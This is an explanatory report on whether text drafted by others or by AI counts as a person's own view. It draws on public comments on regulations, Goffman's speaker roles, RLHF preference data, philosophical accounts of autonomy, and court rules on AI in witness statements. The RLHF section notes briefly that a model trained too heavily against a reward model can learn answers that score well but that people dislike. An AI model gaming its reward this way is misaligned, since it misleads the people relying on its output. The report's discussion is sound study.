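# Endorsement and authorship as tests of genuine human input

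## What do authorship and endorsement mean?

Authorship and endorsement are two tests of whether a text counts as a person's own view. Under the authorship test, the person must have written it. Under the endorsement test, the person need only have read and approved it. The tests usually give the same result, because people who write and send something have normally approved it. They give different results when someone else wrote the text, as speechwriters, lawyers and organisers of letter campaigns have long done. Language models, which are AI systems that produce text on request, can now do this for anyone at almost no cost. People use them to draft comments on proposed regulations, answers to survey questions, and the feedback that AI companies collect to train further models. The term AI drafting covers any case where a language model writes all or part of a text that a person then accepts,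 edits or rejects.

### One comment, five routes

Suppose a town proposes to ban overnight parking on residential streets. One resident works nights at a hospital, gets home at four in the morning and has no driveway. She is against the ban but would accept a permit scheme. A comment opposing the ban then reaches the town's traffic board with her name on it. It could have got there in at least five ways, which differ in how much she had to do with it:

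1. No knowledge. Someone takes her name and address from a mailing list and files the comment. She finds out later, or never.
2. One-click approval. A campaign group emails her a comment that a language model wrote. It calls any limit on street parking an attack on working families. She presses "send in my name".
3. Light edits. She gets the same draft, changes "working families" to "hospital staff", and sends it.
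4. Bullet points. She types four notes into a chatbot (night shift, home at four, no driveway, permits would be fine). The chatbot turns them into three paragraphs, which she reads and sends.
5. Own words. She writes the comment herself.

Text is falsely attributed when someone submits it in the name of a person who neither wrote nor approved it, as can happen without that person's knowledge. For example, Bowling (2026), in *New Mexico AG finds 'substantial share' of Project Jupiter public comments raise concerns*, reports that an Albuquerque resident complained that someone had put her name to comments in favour of a data centre without her knowledge.

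Stated exactly, the authorship test is that input counts as a person's own only if that person composed its content and its wording. The endorsement test is that input counts as a person's own if that person read it and approved it, whoever wrote it. Applied to the parking comment, they give these results:

| Route | Source of the content | Source of the wording | Authorship test | Endorsement test |
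|---|---|---|---|---|
| No knowledge | someone else | someone else | fails | fails |
| One-click approval | campaign and model | model | fails | passes, if she read it |
| Light edits | mostly campaign and model | mostly model | fails | passes, if she read it |
| Bullet points | resident | model | fails, on wording alone | passes |
| Own words | resident | resident | passes | passes |

So only text in her own words passes the authorship test, while all text except what she had no knowledge of passes the endorsement test. The tests conflict only over text that she approved but did not compose.

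Neither line is as sharp as the table makes it look. Authorship is a matter of degree. In the lightly edited comment, she wrote only the phrase "hospital staff". Someone who cared only about content, not wording, would say the bullet-point comment passes the authorship test. Endorsement requires her to have read the comment, but a click shows only that she pressed a button. If she skimmed the subject line and clicked, the comment fails the endorsement test, but the traffic board receives the same file as if she had read every sentence.

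A person can also write something without endorsing it. Say the resident types a furious comment at five in the morning and decides not to send it, but her brother submits it anyway. The authorship test, as worded, rules out text that the named person did not compose, but it doesn't address whether that person wanted anyone to see it. Anyone who relies on the test will probably want to add a condition about sending.

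Official definitions draw a similar distinction. In *Adoption of Recommendations* (2021), the Administrative Conference of the United States, which advises federal agencies on their procedures, recommended how to handle unusual kinds of public comment. It defined computer-generated comments by whether their "substantive content" came from software or people, and falsely attributed comments as those "attributed to people who did not submit them". The one-click parking comment is therefore computer-generated but not falsely attributed. The bullet-point comment is harder to place, because software supplied the sentences and the resident supplied the substance. The Conference's definition of false attribution also differs slightly from the one used here. If the campaign group files the comment for the resident with her agreement, then strictly speaking she did not submit it. But she approved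 it, so it isn't falsely attributed in the sense defined earlier in this report.

### Animator, author and principal

In *Forms of Talk*, the sociologist Erving Goffman (1981) divided the everyday idea of a "speaker" into three roles. The animator physically produces the words, like a "talking machine" in Goffman's image. The author selects the sentiments and the words that express them. The principal is someone "who is committed to what the words say". In ordinary conversation one person fills all three roles, so the single word "speaker" seems good enough.

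Goffman was interested in the exceptions. A person who reads a deposition aloud animates another person's words and has no stake in them. An interpreter at a political speech voices the position of the politician, who may well have got the words from a speechwriter. Everyday storytelling has the same structure. *Interactive Footing* (2007) analyses a conversation in which a woman named Ann tells a story and repeats something her husband Don said. Ann animates the phrase, but Don is its author and has to answer for it.

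These roles describe talk, but they carry over fairly easily to writing. Larsen (2024), in *ChatGPT og afsenderroller*, a Danish article on ChatGPT and the roles of a sender, counts anyone who delivers a message in speech or writing as its animator. Larsen also describes the author as a person or an entity, which could include a language model. Clicking a send button is further from speech, because the person clicking produces no words. Sidnell's *Reframing Footing* reports that the anthropologist Paul Kockelman suggested extending Goffman's scheme from speaking to all human action, which would cover the click.

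In these terms, the authorship test identifies the author and the endorsement test identifies the principal, and neither depends on who the animator is. When the resident sends a text that a model wrote, she is its animator and principal, and the model is its author. If the campaign group files the text for her, the group becomes the animator, but the results of both tests stay the same. In the no-knowledge case, the group presents her as the principal of a position she never took.

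Goffman defines the author as the person who chooses both the sentiments and the words. The bullet-point comment divides that role between the person who supplied the points and the AI that worded them, so people can disagree about who wrote it. He describes the principal as someone whose position the words establish, "whose beliefs have been told", and who is committed by the words. An ordinary speaker fits all three descriptions, but the resident who sends the one-click comment does not. She commits herself in public to opposing any limit on street parking, but the comment does not express her actual belief that permits would be fine.

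Goffman adds that a principal always acts in some capacity, as a member of a group or the holder of an office, and can change capacity while still speaking, which he notes is called "changing hats" in committee meetings. The resident might comment as a neighbour or as the elected representative of the hospital's night staff, and the same sentence would commit different people in each case.

### What an institution may want from the text

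Whether a failed test matters depends on why the recipient wanted the text. Institutions have at least three reasons to ask people for statements, and often more than one applies at a time.

Sometimes the aim is a commitment. A court that takes a signed statement, or a landlord who takes a signed lease, wants something to hold the signer to later. For this purpose, a particular person must take responsibility for particular words, but someone else can write them, as is normal with a lease.

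At other times the aim is to measure opinion. A pollster, or a council that wants to know how many residents oppose the parking ban, treats each answer as evidence of what one person thinks. A single wrong answer does little harm in a large sample, but errors in the same direction skew the total, and collecting more responses won't cancel them out. If two hundred residents send the one-click comment, the board can count two hundred people against the ban but can't tell how many of them would settle for permits.

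The remaining aim is information, meaning facts or arguments the institution did not have. The traffic board may not have known that hospital staff come home at four in the morning to streets without driveways, or that some opponents of the ban would accept permits. A comment that makes these points is useful even if its wording is borrowed, but the campaign's draft makes neither.

American federal rulemaking mixes these aims. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, as the Administrative Conference notes, agencies must give the public a chance to submit "data, views, or arguments" on a proposed rule. The *Commenter's Checklist*, which the government's comment website shows to people before they write, puts much more emphasis on information. It says that the process "is not a vote" and that one well-supported comment is often more influential than a thousand form letters. The EPA, the federal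 environmental regulator, gives nearly the same advice but adds that public support or opposition may help guide important policies, so it also treats comments partly as a measure of opinion. The Administrative Conference's recommendation expressly does not address what weight, if any, agencies should give to the number of comments on one side.

The name on a comment can be part of the information it provides. The Conference warns that false attribution may lower a comment's value, especially where the commenter claims "situational knowledge". A parking board can learn from the statement "I get home at four and have nowhere to park" only if it is true of the person named. If software invented the statement and attached a name from a mailing list, the board has learned nothing true about the street. False attribution would do much less to lower the value of an argument about how other towns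 run permit schemes, because the board can check that argument without knowing who sent it.

### Preference data, reward models and RLHF

AI companies also collect human judgements in bulk, mostly as approvals. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) made this standard practice. Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error. The system acts, a reward function scores the result, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. A reward function is easy to write for a board game, but nobody knows how to write one for "a helpful answer to a worried person". *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, summarises RLHF as replacing the hand-written reward function with a model of people's preferences.

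Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the basic recipe in three steps. First, developers take a language model that has learned to continue text and train it on example questions and answers until it responds usably to requests. Next, they collect people's preferences and train a second model to predict them. Finally, they use the second model to score the first model's answers and adjust the first model to score better.

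The middle step uses preference data, which records which of two or more model outputs people judged better. Companies pay people called annotators to write, label or compare texts for training or testing AI models. In the usual arrangement, which *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes, an annotator sees a question and two answers written by a language model and picks one. Some early projects had annotators mark on an eight-point scale how strongly they preferred one answer, but according to Lambert, the training used only which answer they preferred. Lambert says comparison works so well because telling a good answer from a bad one is much easier than producing a good one.

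The reward model, which learns from these records, is a language model modified to take in a question and an answer and return a single number. Developers usually relate these scores to human choices with the Bradley–Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons. If d is the score of answer A minus the score of answer B, the predicted probability that a person prefers A is 1 / (1 + e^(−d)). Equal scores give 50%, a one-point lead gives about 73%, and a two-point lead gives about 88%. In training, the penalty is minus the logarithm of the probability the reward model gave to the annotator's choice. The penalty is about 0.13 if the model scored the chosen answer two points above the other, and about 2.13 if it scored it two points below. The larger penalty changes the model's scores much more. The formula uses only the difference between scores, so adding ten points to every answer would not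 change the predictions.

Annotators are not involved in the last step. The language model generates several answers to each prompt, the reward model scores them, and training shifts the language model towards the answers that scored well. The reward model substitutes for human judgement and can score more answers than any workforce could. Lambert calls its score a proxy at best, and a language model trained too heavily to raise that score can end up producing answers that score well but that people don't like. Patterns in the annotators' original choices, such as a preference for longer answers, can also pass into the finished model.

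RLHF is now one part of a longer training process that also includes methods that reward answers a computer can check, such as solutions to mathematics problems. AI systems now supply some of the preference labels too, and Lambert writes that the proportions are unknown for the latest models.

The two tests need care here, because choosing between two answers is a narrower act than approving a comment. Lambert stresses that the chosen answer is often incorrect. The annotator only preferred it to the alternative shown, and both may have been wrong. An annotator who picks A may still think poorly of it. They have endorsed only the judgement "A is better than B", which is their own work in a way that the text of A is not.

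It is less clear whose position the judgement represents. Annotators work from detailed written instructions, and Lambert lists as an open question whether they follow those instructions or their own values. If they follow the instructions, the company that wrote them may be the principal of the choice, in Goffman's sense.

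## Can approval alone make a view one's own?

Philosophers have argued for decades over what makes a desire or value a person's own rather than something that merely happens to them. On endorsement accounts, a desire is a person's own if they approve of it on reflection. On historical accounts, how they came to have the desire and to approve of it also matters. This dispute is about attitudes, not texts, but it is philosophy's closest parallel to the disagreement between the endorsement and authorship tests.

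### Frankfurt's two addicts

The best-known endorsement account comes from Harry Frankfurt's paper "Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person" (1971). Frankfurt separated first-order desires, such as wanting a cigarette, from second-order desires, which are desires about one's own desires. He was most interested in cases where someone wants a particular desire to move them to act.

Frankfurt compared two addicts who both crave a drug. The unwilling addict hates the craving and wants to act on his desire to stay clean. When he takes the drug anyway, he can truthfully say that a force other than his own moved him. The willing addict is glad of the craving and would try to bring it back if it faded. His craving is his own, even though he couldn't resist it if he tried. On Frankfurt's condition, a desire is a person's own if they identify with it, meaning that they want it to move them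 to act.

This raises the question of what makes the second-order desire one's own. If the answer is a third-order desire, there is no obvious place to stop. In "The Faintest Passion" (1992), Frankfurt answered that approval needs no further approval once the person is satisfied with it, which means only that they have no inclination to change it. On this view, how they came to be satisfied does not matter. He had already accepted this in "Three Concepts of Free Action" (1975), where he called the causes of a person's identification with a desire irrelevant to whether they act on it freely.

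### Accounts that look at history

Gerald Dworkin thought the causes did matter. In "Autonomy and Behavior Control" (1976) he defined autonomy as authenticity plus procedural independence. Authenticity is roughly what Frankfurt described. A person has procedural independence if they did not come to identify with the desire through manipulation, deception or the withholding of relevant information. Dworkin later described the task as separating influences that subvert people's critical faculties from those that improve them. He never gave a full list of either.

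John Christman tried to be more exact in "Autonomy and Personal History" (1991). A person is autonomous with respect to a desire under these conditions:

1. The person did not resist the development of the desire when attending to it, or would not have resisted had they attended to it.
2. Nothing that inhibits self-reflection explains this lack of resistance.
3. The reflection is minimally rational and free of self-deception.

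In *Autonomous Agents* (1995), Alfred Mele argues that, roughly, a value is not authentically a person's own if they acquired it in a way that bypassed their capacities for controlling their mental life, they cannot in practice get rid of it, and they did not arrange the process themselves. Because of the last condition, this test does not rule out a dislike of cigarettes that someone pays a hypnotist to instil.

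Mele's best-known example involves two philosophy professors, Ann and Beth. Ann works extremely long hours because, after much thought, she values philosophy above almost everything else. Beth is equally talented but cares more about the rest of her life. Their dean, who wants more output, has brainwashers give Beth values like Ann's without her knowledge. Beth then reflects on her new priorities and approves of them wholeheartedly.

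On Frankfurt's account, the new values are Beth's own; on Mele's, they are not. Frankfurt accepted this sort of result in a 2002 reply to the philosopher John Martin Fischer, writing that someone whom a manipulator has given a new character is responsible for the choices that flow from it, because circumstances outside our control shape all of us anyway. On Christman's account, the result depends on whether one asks the old Beth or the new one. The old Beth would surely have resisted if she had noticed what was going on, but the new Beth may look back and feel grateful. In Christman's later version, in *The Politics of Persons* (2009), the test is whether the person would feel alienated from the desire after reflecting on its history. That test applies to the new Beth, so the result depends on whether the brainwashing also distorted her ability to reflect.

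Historical accounts have the opposite problem with ordinary influence. Nobody chooses their parents or their first language, and a condition strict enough to rule out brainwashing could easily rule out childhood too. Mele's reply is that small children don't yet have the capacities that brainwashing bypasses, and that adults can usually revise what they learned. The accounts then agree about most everyday cases:

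| Source of the attitude | Frankfurt | Dworkin | Christman | Mele |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secret brainwashing, with the victim pleased afterwards | own | not own | depends on whose reflection counts | not own |
| Upbringing, kept after adult reflection | own | own, unless it damaged critical faculties | own, unless the person would have resisted | passes, if the person can revise it |
| Advice that the person weighed | own | own, if honest | own, if no resistance | passes |
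| A good argument that the person came to accept | own | own | own | passes |

("Passes" means only that Mele's condition gives no reason to disqualify the attitude.)

None of these philosophers requires people to have thought of their views themselves. If someone hears a good argument for permits and accepts it, she now favours permits, whoever made the argument. So the authorship test is stricter than any of the historical accounts, and they give it less support than one might expect. They do support requiring approval to be procedurally independent. If a model drafts a comment for the night-shift resident from the earlier example, and she considers it knowing the facts, the draft is like advice. But if the model hides the permit option from her, her approval lacks procedural independence.

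The test is also more lenient than the historical accounts in one respect. The resident could pick up the phrase "an attack on working families" from a manipulative radio campaign and type it herself. Her comment would pass the authorship test, but Dworkin would also consider how the campaign influenced her.

To approve a text, unlike a desire, the resident also has to compare the words with what she thinks. She can be clear about her view and still miss a sentence that doesn't match it. Frankfurt's account doesn't cover this mistake, because his addicts know which craving they are judging.

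### The case for endorsement

People have long accepted ghostwritten words as the speaker's view. Alexander Hamilton drafted much of George Washington's Farewell Address of 1796, yet historians still cite it for what Washington thought about political parties and foreign alliances. In Goffman's terms, Washington was the principal, which was what mattered to readers. Petitions are an even clearer case. If ten thousand people each wrote their own sentence instead of signing the same one, it would be much harder to tell what they jointly wanted.

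A defender of authorship can reply that Washington did much more than approve. He sent Hamilton an earlier draft with his main points and edited what came back. That is closer to the resident typing bullet points into a chatbot than to her pressing "send in my name". Signing a petition can commit someone to a demand, but people don't read petitions to learn what each signer would have said unprompted.

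The case for endorsement is stronger for second-language writers. Someone who has lived in a town for twenty years may understand the parking proposal perfectly and still be unable to write three formal paragraphs of English about it. People can usually recognise a correct sentence in a second language before they can produce one. An authorship test would leave the council with either clumsy comments from these residents or none at all. Endorsement is less reliable for tone, because a reader who can follow the draft may still not notice that "I have concerns about the ban" is milder than they meant.

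Requiring authorship can silence people who communicate through assistive devices. Weinberg, Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues (2026) report in *I, Robot?* that users of these devices typically compose 12 to 18 words a minute, compared with 125 to 185 in ordinary speech. At those rates, a 150-word contribution to a public meeting takes about a minute to say aloud and eight to twelve minutes to type. In the team's earlier research, some users under time pressure willingly gave up some authorship to a language model for speed. Others worried about authenticity and about AI changing how they saw themselves.

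The lead author, Tobias Weinberg, has a speech impairment and has typed to communicate for over a decade. For the 2026 study, he logged seven months of his own conversations, trained a model on them, and used its suggestions daily for three months. The model picked up his multicultural way of talking, but it was "well-behaved" and left out part of how he talks. He had avoided swear words and certain jokes because he knew the app was recording, and before training he removed further expressions that he didn't want a model producing on its own. This is one person's account of himself, and he also designed the system, so it can't show how common the problem is. It does show that training a model on a person's own words is not enough to make its suggestions sound like them.

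The same paper raises the most troubling problem for an endorsement test. Accepting a suggestion takes one tap, but rejecting or editing it can take far more effort for someone who types slowly. The people for whom an endorsement test is most justified are therefore under the most pressure to approve something that is only nearly right. Weinberg and colleagues did not measure the effort of reviewing suggestions, so the size of this effect is unknown.

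Facilitated communication, in which a helper supports the hand or arm of a disabled person who is typing, also gives reason to be wary of taking approval on trust. Wheeler and colleagues (1993) tested it with twelve autistic people and nine facilitators by showing each member of a pair a picture that the other could not see. When the pictures differed, none of the typed answers named the autistic person's picture, and some named the facilitator's. The facilitators were sincere and did not know they were writing the messages. An endorsement test would not have caught this, because the same helper would have typed the approval.

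Defenders of endorsement can accept all this and still hold their position. Those sessions went wrong because the text never recorded any approval from the disabled person. Weinberg can read a suggestion, delete it and type something else, so when he keeps a sentence he didn't write, the approval is still his own.

### The case for authorship

Writing is partly a way of finding out what one thinks. The philosopher Charles Taylor argued in "What Is Human Agency?" (1977) that people often start with only an inarticulate sense of what matters to them, and that putting it into words helps to shape it. The resident may start writing with only the thought that she hates the ban. When she has to explain what the town should do about its crowded streets, she discovers that she would accept permits. If she had received a finished draft, she might never have considered that question, and would have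 approved a less developed view than the one she reached by writing.

If, as Taylor argues, finding words for a vague feeling gives it shape, then words supplied by someone else, or by an AI, can give it a different one. Weinberg and colleagues cite experiments in which opinionated writing assistants influenced both what people wrote and what they believed afterwards.

Approval is also easy to give, which limits what it can reveal. Suppose the campaign group has five drafts and the resident would have approved any of four, including one that welcomes permits and one that rejects them. Her click shows that the draft she received was not bad enough to refuse. Whoever chose that draft decided what the comment would say, and she would have decided that herself if she had written it. Even careful approval may be less reliable than it looks, because people sometimes defend a choice they never made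 when an experimenter secretly swaps it for their own, an effect called choice blindness.

Defenders of endorsement can answer that this argument counts only against bad approval. Frankfurt required reflection, and glancing at an email involves little of it. The campaign could show the resident several drafts side by side, or ask her about permits. Writing something oneself does not guarantee thought either. People write in slogans, repeat what their neighbours say, and put down whatever gets a form finished.

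These replies seem right to me about ownership, but they leave a significant problem with evidence. Once the resident has compared drafts, answered a question about permits and corrected the sentences that don't fit, she has done much of the thinking that writing the text herself would have required. But a reader who sees only the final text can't tell whether she did any of it. Text she wrote herself at least shows which points occurred to her without prompting.

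But people aren't always honest about authorship. Weinberg and colleagues describe the "AI Ghostwriter Effect", a term from Fiona Draxler and colleagues, in which people often don't feel that they own AI-generated text yet still declare themselves its author. They felt more ownership mainly when they had more influence over the text, and personalising the model did not remove the effect. So an institution that asks "did you write this?" may get a yes from people who don't think they did.

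### Courts hold people to statements they adopted

Courts have had to settle these questions, and they use both tests. American evidence law has a version of the endorsement test for statements offered against someone. Courts generally exclude hearsay, which is roughly a statement made outside the courtroom and offered to prove that what it says is true. Under Rule 801(d)(2) of the Federal Rules of Evidence, in the text Indiana University reproduces, a statement offered against an opposing party doesn't count as hearsay if the party made it or if it is one "the party manifested that it adopted or believed to be true". Lawyers call the second kind adoptive admissions.

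Suppose the campaign's letter says that the resident has parked on the street every night for ten years. She approves it, and the town later sues her over unpaid parking charges. The town could offer the letter as evidence against her even though she wrote none of it. She could still dispute what it says, because an adoptive admission isn't conclusive.

According to the textbook *Understanding Evidence* (2018), possessing a document is not enough to adopt its contents, but using it may be. In a dispute over the sale of a San Francisco petrol station, Judge Tallman of the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that the trial court should have admitted a third party's appraisal as a statement the buyer had adopted. The buyer claimed to have overpaid, and the appraisal put the value well above either side's estimate. The Ninth Circuit (2016) reached the opposite conclusion about statements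 a party's daughter made in a recorded jail call. Before a jury hears a third party's words as someone's admission, the judge must find enough background facts to support the claim that the person adopted them.

New York's rule on adopted statements comes very close to this report's endorsement test. The New York State Unified Court System's *Admission by Adopted Statement* allows assent by conduct, and cites a 1910 case about a shrug. But the party must have "fully known and fully understood" the statement, which includes having read it or learned its contents, so a click on an unread email would not be enough.

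The usual justification for admitting a party's own statements is that people can't reasonably complain that they had no chance to cross-examine themselves. The rule only allows statements to be used against the party who made or adopted them, so the town can use the campaign's letter against the resident who adopted it, but she can't use the rule to put the letter before the jury as her own testimony.

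### Witnesses must use their own words

Approval alone is not enough for a trial witness statement in the Business and Property Courts of England and Wales, because the statement is meant to record what the witness remembers. Practice Direction 57AC requires the witness to sign a confirmation that the statement "sets out only my personal knowledge and recollection, in my own words". The witness's lawyer normally signs a separate certificate of compliance. If a party breaks the rules, the judge can strike out the statement, order a new draft, impose costs or make the witness give the evidence orally.

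The reasoning resembles a historical account of ownership. The practice direction describes memory as "fluid and malleable" and warns that influences can alter it without the person noticing. A witness who sincerely approves a false sentence may by then remember it as true, so their approval can't undo the change to their memory. For the same reason, lawyers should avoid leading questions on important disputed matters and limit the number of drafts.

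Lawyers may still do most of the drafting, provided that the content comes from their record of what the witness told them, where one exists. If something is missing, they must ask an open question rather than fill the gap by "proposing content for approval, amendment or rejection by the witness". AI drafting works in almost exactly that way. The English rule is therefore strict about where the content came from and somewhat looser about wording. Under the general rule for civil courts, a statement should be in the witness's own words "if practicable". Witnesses may also use any language in which they could give oral evidence, so second-language speakers need not have someone else write for them. The party relying on a foreign-language statement must file a translation.

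Courts in New South Wales restrict the use of generative AI in witness statements. The District Court of New South Wales' *Generative AI Practice Note* (2024) adopts the state Supreme Court's note, and the Local Court of New South Wales' *Practice Note* extended it to that court from 12 January 2026. Under the version the Supreme Court issued on 28 January 2025, nobody may use generative AI to produce the content of a witness statement, or for "altering, embellishing, strengthening or diluting or otherwise rephrasing" a witness's evidence, and the statement must disclose that nobody did so. The ban does not cover spelling correction, transcription, translation or merely preparatory work. The resident's bullet-point comment would be unacceptable as a witness statement in these courts even if every fact in it came from her. Chief Justice Bell (2025) invited lawyers' submissions on the note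 in November 2025.

England has no equivalent rule yet. The Civil Justice Council, which advises on civil procedure in England and Wales, consulted on one in February 2026. Its interim report, *Use of AI for Preparing Court Documents* (2026), proposed that lawyers declare that AI had not generated the content of a trial witness statement, and it counted rephrasing as generating content. The final report, published in October, recommends that witnesses of fact declare that no AI tool "generated or influenced" the substance of their statement (Legal Futures, *Witnesses of fact and experts "should have to declare AI use" to court*, 2026). The stated aim is for them to give evidence in their own words. The report makes 15 recommendations, some of them for the legal profession's regulators or the Council itself (Local Government Lawyer, *Civil Justice Council calls for new practice direction on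 AI use*, 2026). The witness declaration won't bind anyone unless the committee that writes the procedural rules adopts it.

"Influenced" is a very broad word. Law360's *Lawyers Left Guessing On AI Influence In Witness Statements* reports lawyers' worries that it could cover even routine preparation and research. It is also unclear whether a tool that only rewords a sentence influences its substance. The interim proposal would have expressly covered rewording, but the final wording covers only substance, even though the stated reason for it is about words.

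The Council would not require anyone to declare that AI helped to write a legal argument if a named lawyer takes professional responsibility for it. New South Wales also allows AI in written submissions if the author verifies the citations without relying solely on another AI tool. Judges, like the traffic board, can check an argument regardless of who wrote it, but they have no similar way to check a recollection. According to the law firm CMS, the Lady Chief Justice, Baroness Carr, told a parliamentary committee in June 2026 that many judges find AI-assisted submissions from people without lawyers easier to digest.

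CMS also describes a case in which witnesses used AI without adequate records. In *Godwin v Godwin* (2026), two brothers disagreed about how to lay their father's body to rest. One brother and his former wife had put their witness statements through ChatGPT. The statements acknowledged limited help from a "digital assistant" with grammar, spelling and presentation, and both witnesses insisted that it had not added, removed or rearranged any words. They said they had written first drafts themselves, but the court never received them. The judge could not rule out that ChatGPT had supplied the phrase "digital assistant". He could not tell whether the statements were in the witnesses' own words, so he treated the evidence cautiously.

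## How do public bodies treat comments that people approved but did not write?

Public bodies accept petitions, form letters and letters drafted by a lawyer or neighbour, and they usually treat the comment as the signer's own. In effect they apply the endorsement test, but they mostly don't check whether signers endorse the text, and they rarely ask for the assurances that English courts want from witnesses. The weight of an approved text then depends on who receives it. Federal regulators in the United States look mainly for facts and arguments, so further copies of a letter give them nothing new. Elected officials also care how many people object, which gives campaigners a reason to send copies and sometimes to fake them.

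### What federal agencies owe a commenter

Most federal regulations are made through notice-and-comment rulemaking. The agency publishes a proposed rule and invites comments, staff put the comments in a public file called a docket, and the agency considers them before it issues the final rule. In *Perez v. Mortgage Bankers Association* (2015), the Supreme Court said that an agency must consider and respond to significant comments. Roughly, a comment is significant if its point, if correct, would give the agency a reason to change the rule. A court can set aside a rule if the agency ignored a significant comment.

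Marcum and Paine (2026) note in *How Many Comments is a Lot?* that the Administrative Procedure Act does not require agencies to consider the number of comments they receive. Both used to read and answer public comments as federal officials, and they write that a large number of comments can hide the few with information that would improve a rule.

Suppose a federal agency had proposed the overnight parking ban, and ten thousand people sent in the campaign's one-click letter. Each copy would be a valid comment, but the agency would have to address the letter's argument only once, so extra copies would have very little legal effect. A single comment about hospital staff who get home at four in the morning could require a further response, whether the resident typed it herself or a chatbot turned her notes into paragraphs.

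The EPA often posts one representative form letter in place of thousands of identical ones. When the comment period closed in October 2026, its docket for a rule on which waters federal law protects showed 121,798 comments received and only 2,095 posted. In *GSA Closed the Comment Count Loophole on Regulations.gov*, Marcum and Haddad (2026) found 47 records in that docket that each stood for a mass campaign. These campaigns probably explain much of the gap.

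A panel description in the Federalist Society's *Public Input in Agency Rulemaking* describes a "major disconnect" between the public, which tends to see commenting as a vote, and regulators, who value technical information. Some scholars and campaigners partly side with the public. An author at the Center for Progressive Reform, a think tank, argues that agencies should take mass comments more seriously as expressions of what people want, and cites the more than four million comments on the EPA's Clean Power Plan in 2014 as evidence that people are eager to take part.

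The disagreement matters more as the number of comments grows. Marcum and Paine counted comments published on regulations.gov, the website that most agencies use. The yearly average rose from about 46,000 in 2000–2007 to 279,000 in 2008–2015 and 1.52 million in 2016–2025. The earliest figures are less reliable because agencies moved to the site gradually. The rise came from enormous organised responses to a few dockets, not from agencies opening more dockets. Such responses have become more common over time.

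### Mass, computer-generated and falsely attributed comments

Recommendation 2021-1 of the Administrative Conference, the federal advisory body, covers mass comments, computer-generated comments and falsely attributed comments. Mass comments are those that members of the public submit in large volumes, often as identical letters that an organisation has arranged. The research report behind the recommendation, by Steven Balla and colleagues, used much the same division. It called falsely attributed comments "malattributed", according to the summary in The Living Library's *Mass, Computer-Generated, and Fraudulent Comments*.

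The categories of mass, computer-generated and falsely attributed comments overlap because they concern different facts: how many comments arrived, where their content came from, and whether the named people submitted them. If a campaign uses a language model to write 20,000 differently worded letters and every signer reads and approves one, the letters are mass comments and computer-generated, but not falsely attributed. If a consultant types one letter by hand and signs it with a stranger's name, the letter is only falsely attributed.

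Each remedy also addresses only one category of comment. Danielle Schulkin, a lawyer at the Conference, describes several in *Improving the Management of Public Comments in a Digital Age* (The Regulatory Review, 2021). Deduplication software groups matching form letters so that staff can read the text once, but it presumably works less well on letters that a model has reworded for each sender. A reCAPTCHA test can stop a program from submitting comments, but not a person who fills in the form with someone else's name. The recommendation relies largely on victims to address false attribution, advising agencies to let people report comments they did not submit and ask for the comment or their name to be removed.

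Everyone involved in drafting the recommendation agreed that using other people's identities was wrong, but some participants also wanted agencies to discourage mass campaigns outright, arguing that rulemaking is not a popular vote and the letters only create work. Others replied that agencies can learn from mass comments about public values, or about how many people are likely to comply with a rule. Some defended computer-generated comments because they said a bot could help an agency by finding broken links and wrong legal citations in a proposed rule. The Conference did not settle these arguments and gave advice on handling the comments regardless of their value.

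The Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS) returned to the subject of public comments in April 2026, when it advertised for consultants on a project about processing them, according to Notice & Comment's *ACUS Update* (2026). In October it published a request for information on how agencies collect, share and answer comments. PolicyRisk's *Gov Wants Tips on Faster App Decisions* gives the deadline for replies as 28 December 2026.

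A bill from Clay Higgins, a Republican congressman from Louisiana, would put some of these ideas into law. The *Comment Integrity and Management Act* (2026) calls mass comments "a vital part of the regulatory process". Agencies would have to label them, and could post a single sample with the number of matching submissions. The bill defines a computer-generated comment as one whose substance comes primarily from software. Under that definition, the resident's bullet-point comment counts as her own, because she supplied the substance and the chatbot only worded it.

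The bill would also make agencies verify, as far as possible, that "a human being" submitted each comment. This check tests neither authorship nor endorsement, so a consultant who personally filed comments in the names of a thousand other people would pass it. The bill has no provision on false attribution.

### A comment count that anyone could change

Reporters quote comment totals even where the totals have no legal weight, and until September 2026 anyone could alter the total that regulations.gov displayed. The comment form included a question about whether an uploaded file represented several people or organisations, and if so how many. This was useful because a petition with 5,000 signatures arrives as one file. But the website accepted any figure from 1 to 999,999 and added it to the public total without checking.

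Marcum and Haddad tried this on a docket of the Bureau of Land Management, which manages federal land. The docket's comment total rose from 310 to over a million by the next day. By the time they published the result in July, reporters had cited 500,000 comments on proposed rules for federal grants as a sign of public interest. The site showed 496,606 comments received for that docket and 164,654 posted, and even the posted number is a very large response.

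The General Services Administration, which runs the site, removed the question on 4 September. Six days later it rewrote the label to make clear that the figure counts submissions, including unpublished ones, but it did not correct older totals. Marcum and Haddad checked a random sample of 300 proposed rules and found that most counts matched well, with a few strange exceptions. A maintenance order for one model of Airbus aircraft shows 656,575 comments received and four posted. They can't prove that anyone inflated the count, but they found no other explanation.

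The old total included any endorsements that a submitter claimed other people had given, so it was not a reliable count of people who had endorsed something. The fix has a drawback, because a petition with 5,000 real signatures presumably now counts as one submission.

### Why elected officials respond to volume

A legislator who wants to be re-elected has a reason to care how many constituents object. In an experiment reported in *Call Your Legislator* (2015), Daniel Bergan and Richard Cole randomly chose which Michigan state legislators would get phone calls from constituents supporting an anti-bullying bill. The calls raised the probability that a legislator voted for the bill by about 12 percentage points.

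Legislators can't easily tell whether a person wrote what they receive. In a 2020 experiment, Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner sent more than 7,000 state legislators about 32,000 emails, some written by students and the others by GPT-3, an early large language model. The reply rate for the AI-written emails was less than two percentage points lower. The study measured replies rather than votes, and GPT-3's writing was far weaker than that of current models.

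Christopher Cabaldon, a California state senator and former mayor, explains why comments that people approved but did not write bother officials even when the senders are real. In Planning Magazine's *Your Online Public Engagement is Under Attack from AI*, he says that public engagement has relied on "some friction, some effort" to show that a person holds an opinion. A councillor who received forty individually written letters could traditionally infer that forty people had each spent part of an evening writing. Forty signatures on a petition show as many opinions but much less effort, so she can give them less weight. With AI drafting, forty people can each click once and send letters that seem to have taken an evening to write. Every letter may pass the endorsement test and still mislead her about how much the senders care.

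False attribution is a different problem, and officials sometimes discover it only when they reply to a comment. Takemura's *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?* describes two county commissioners in North Carolina who replied to emails supporting a gas pipeline. The constituents named on the emails had not sent them and didn't know what the commissioners were talking about. The emails came through CiviClick, a company that runs advocacy campaigns and was also involved in a much bigger case in California.

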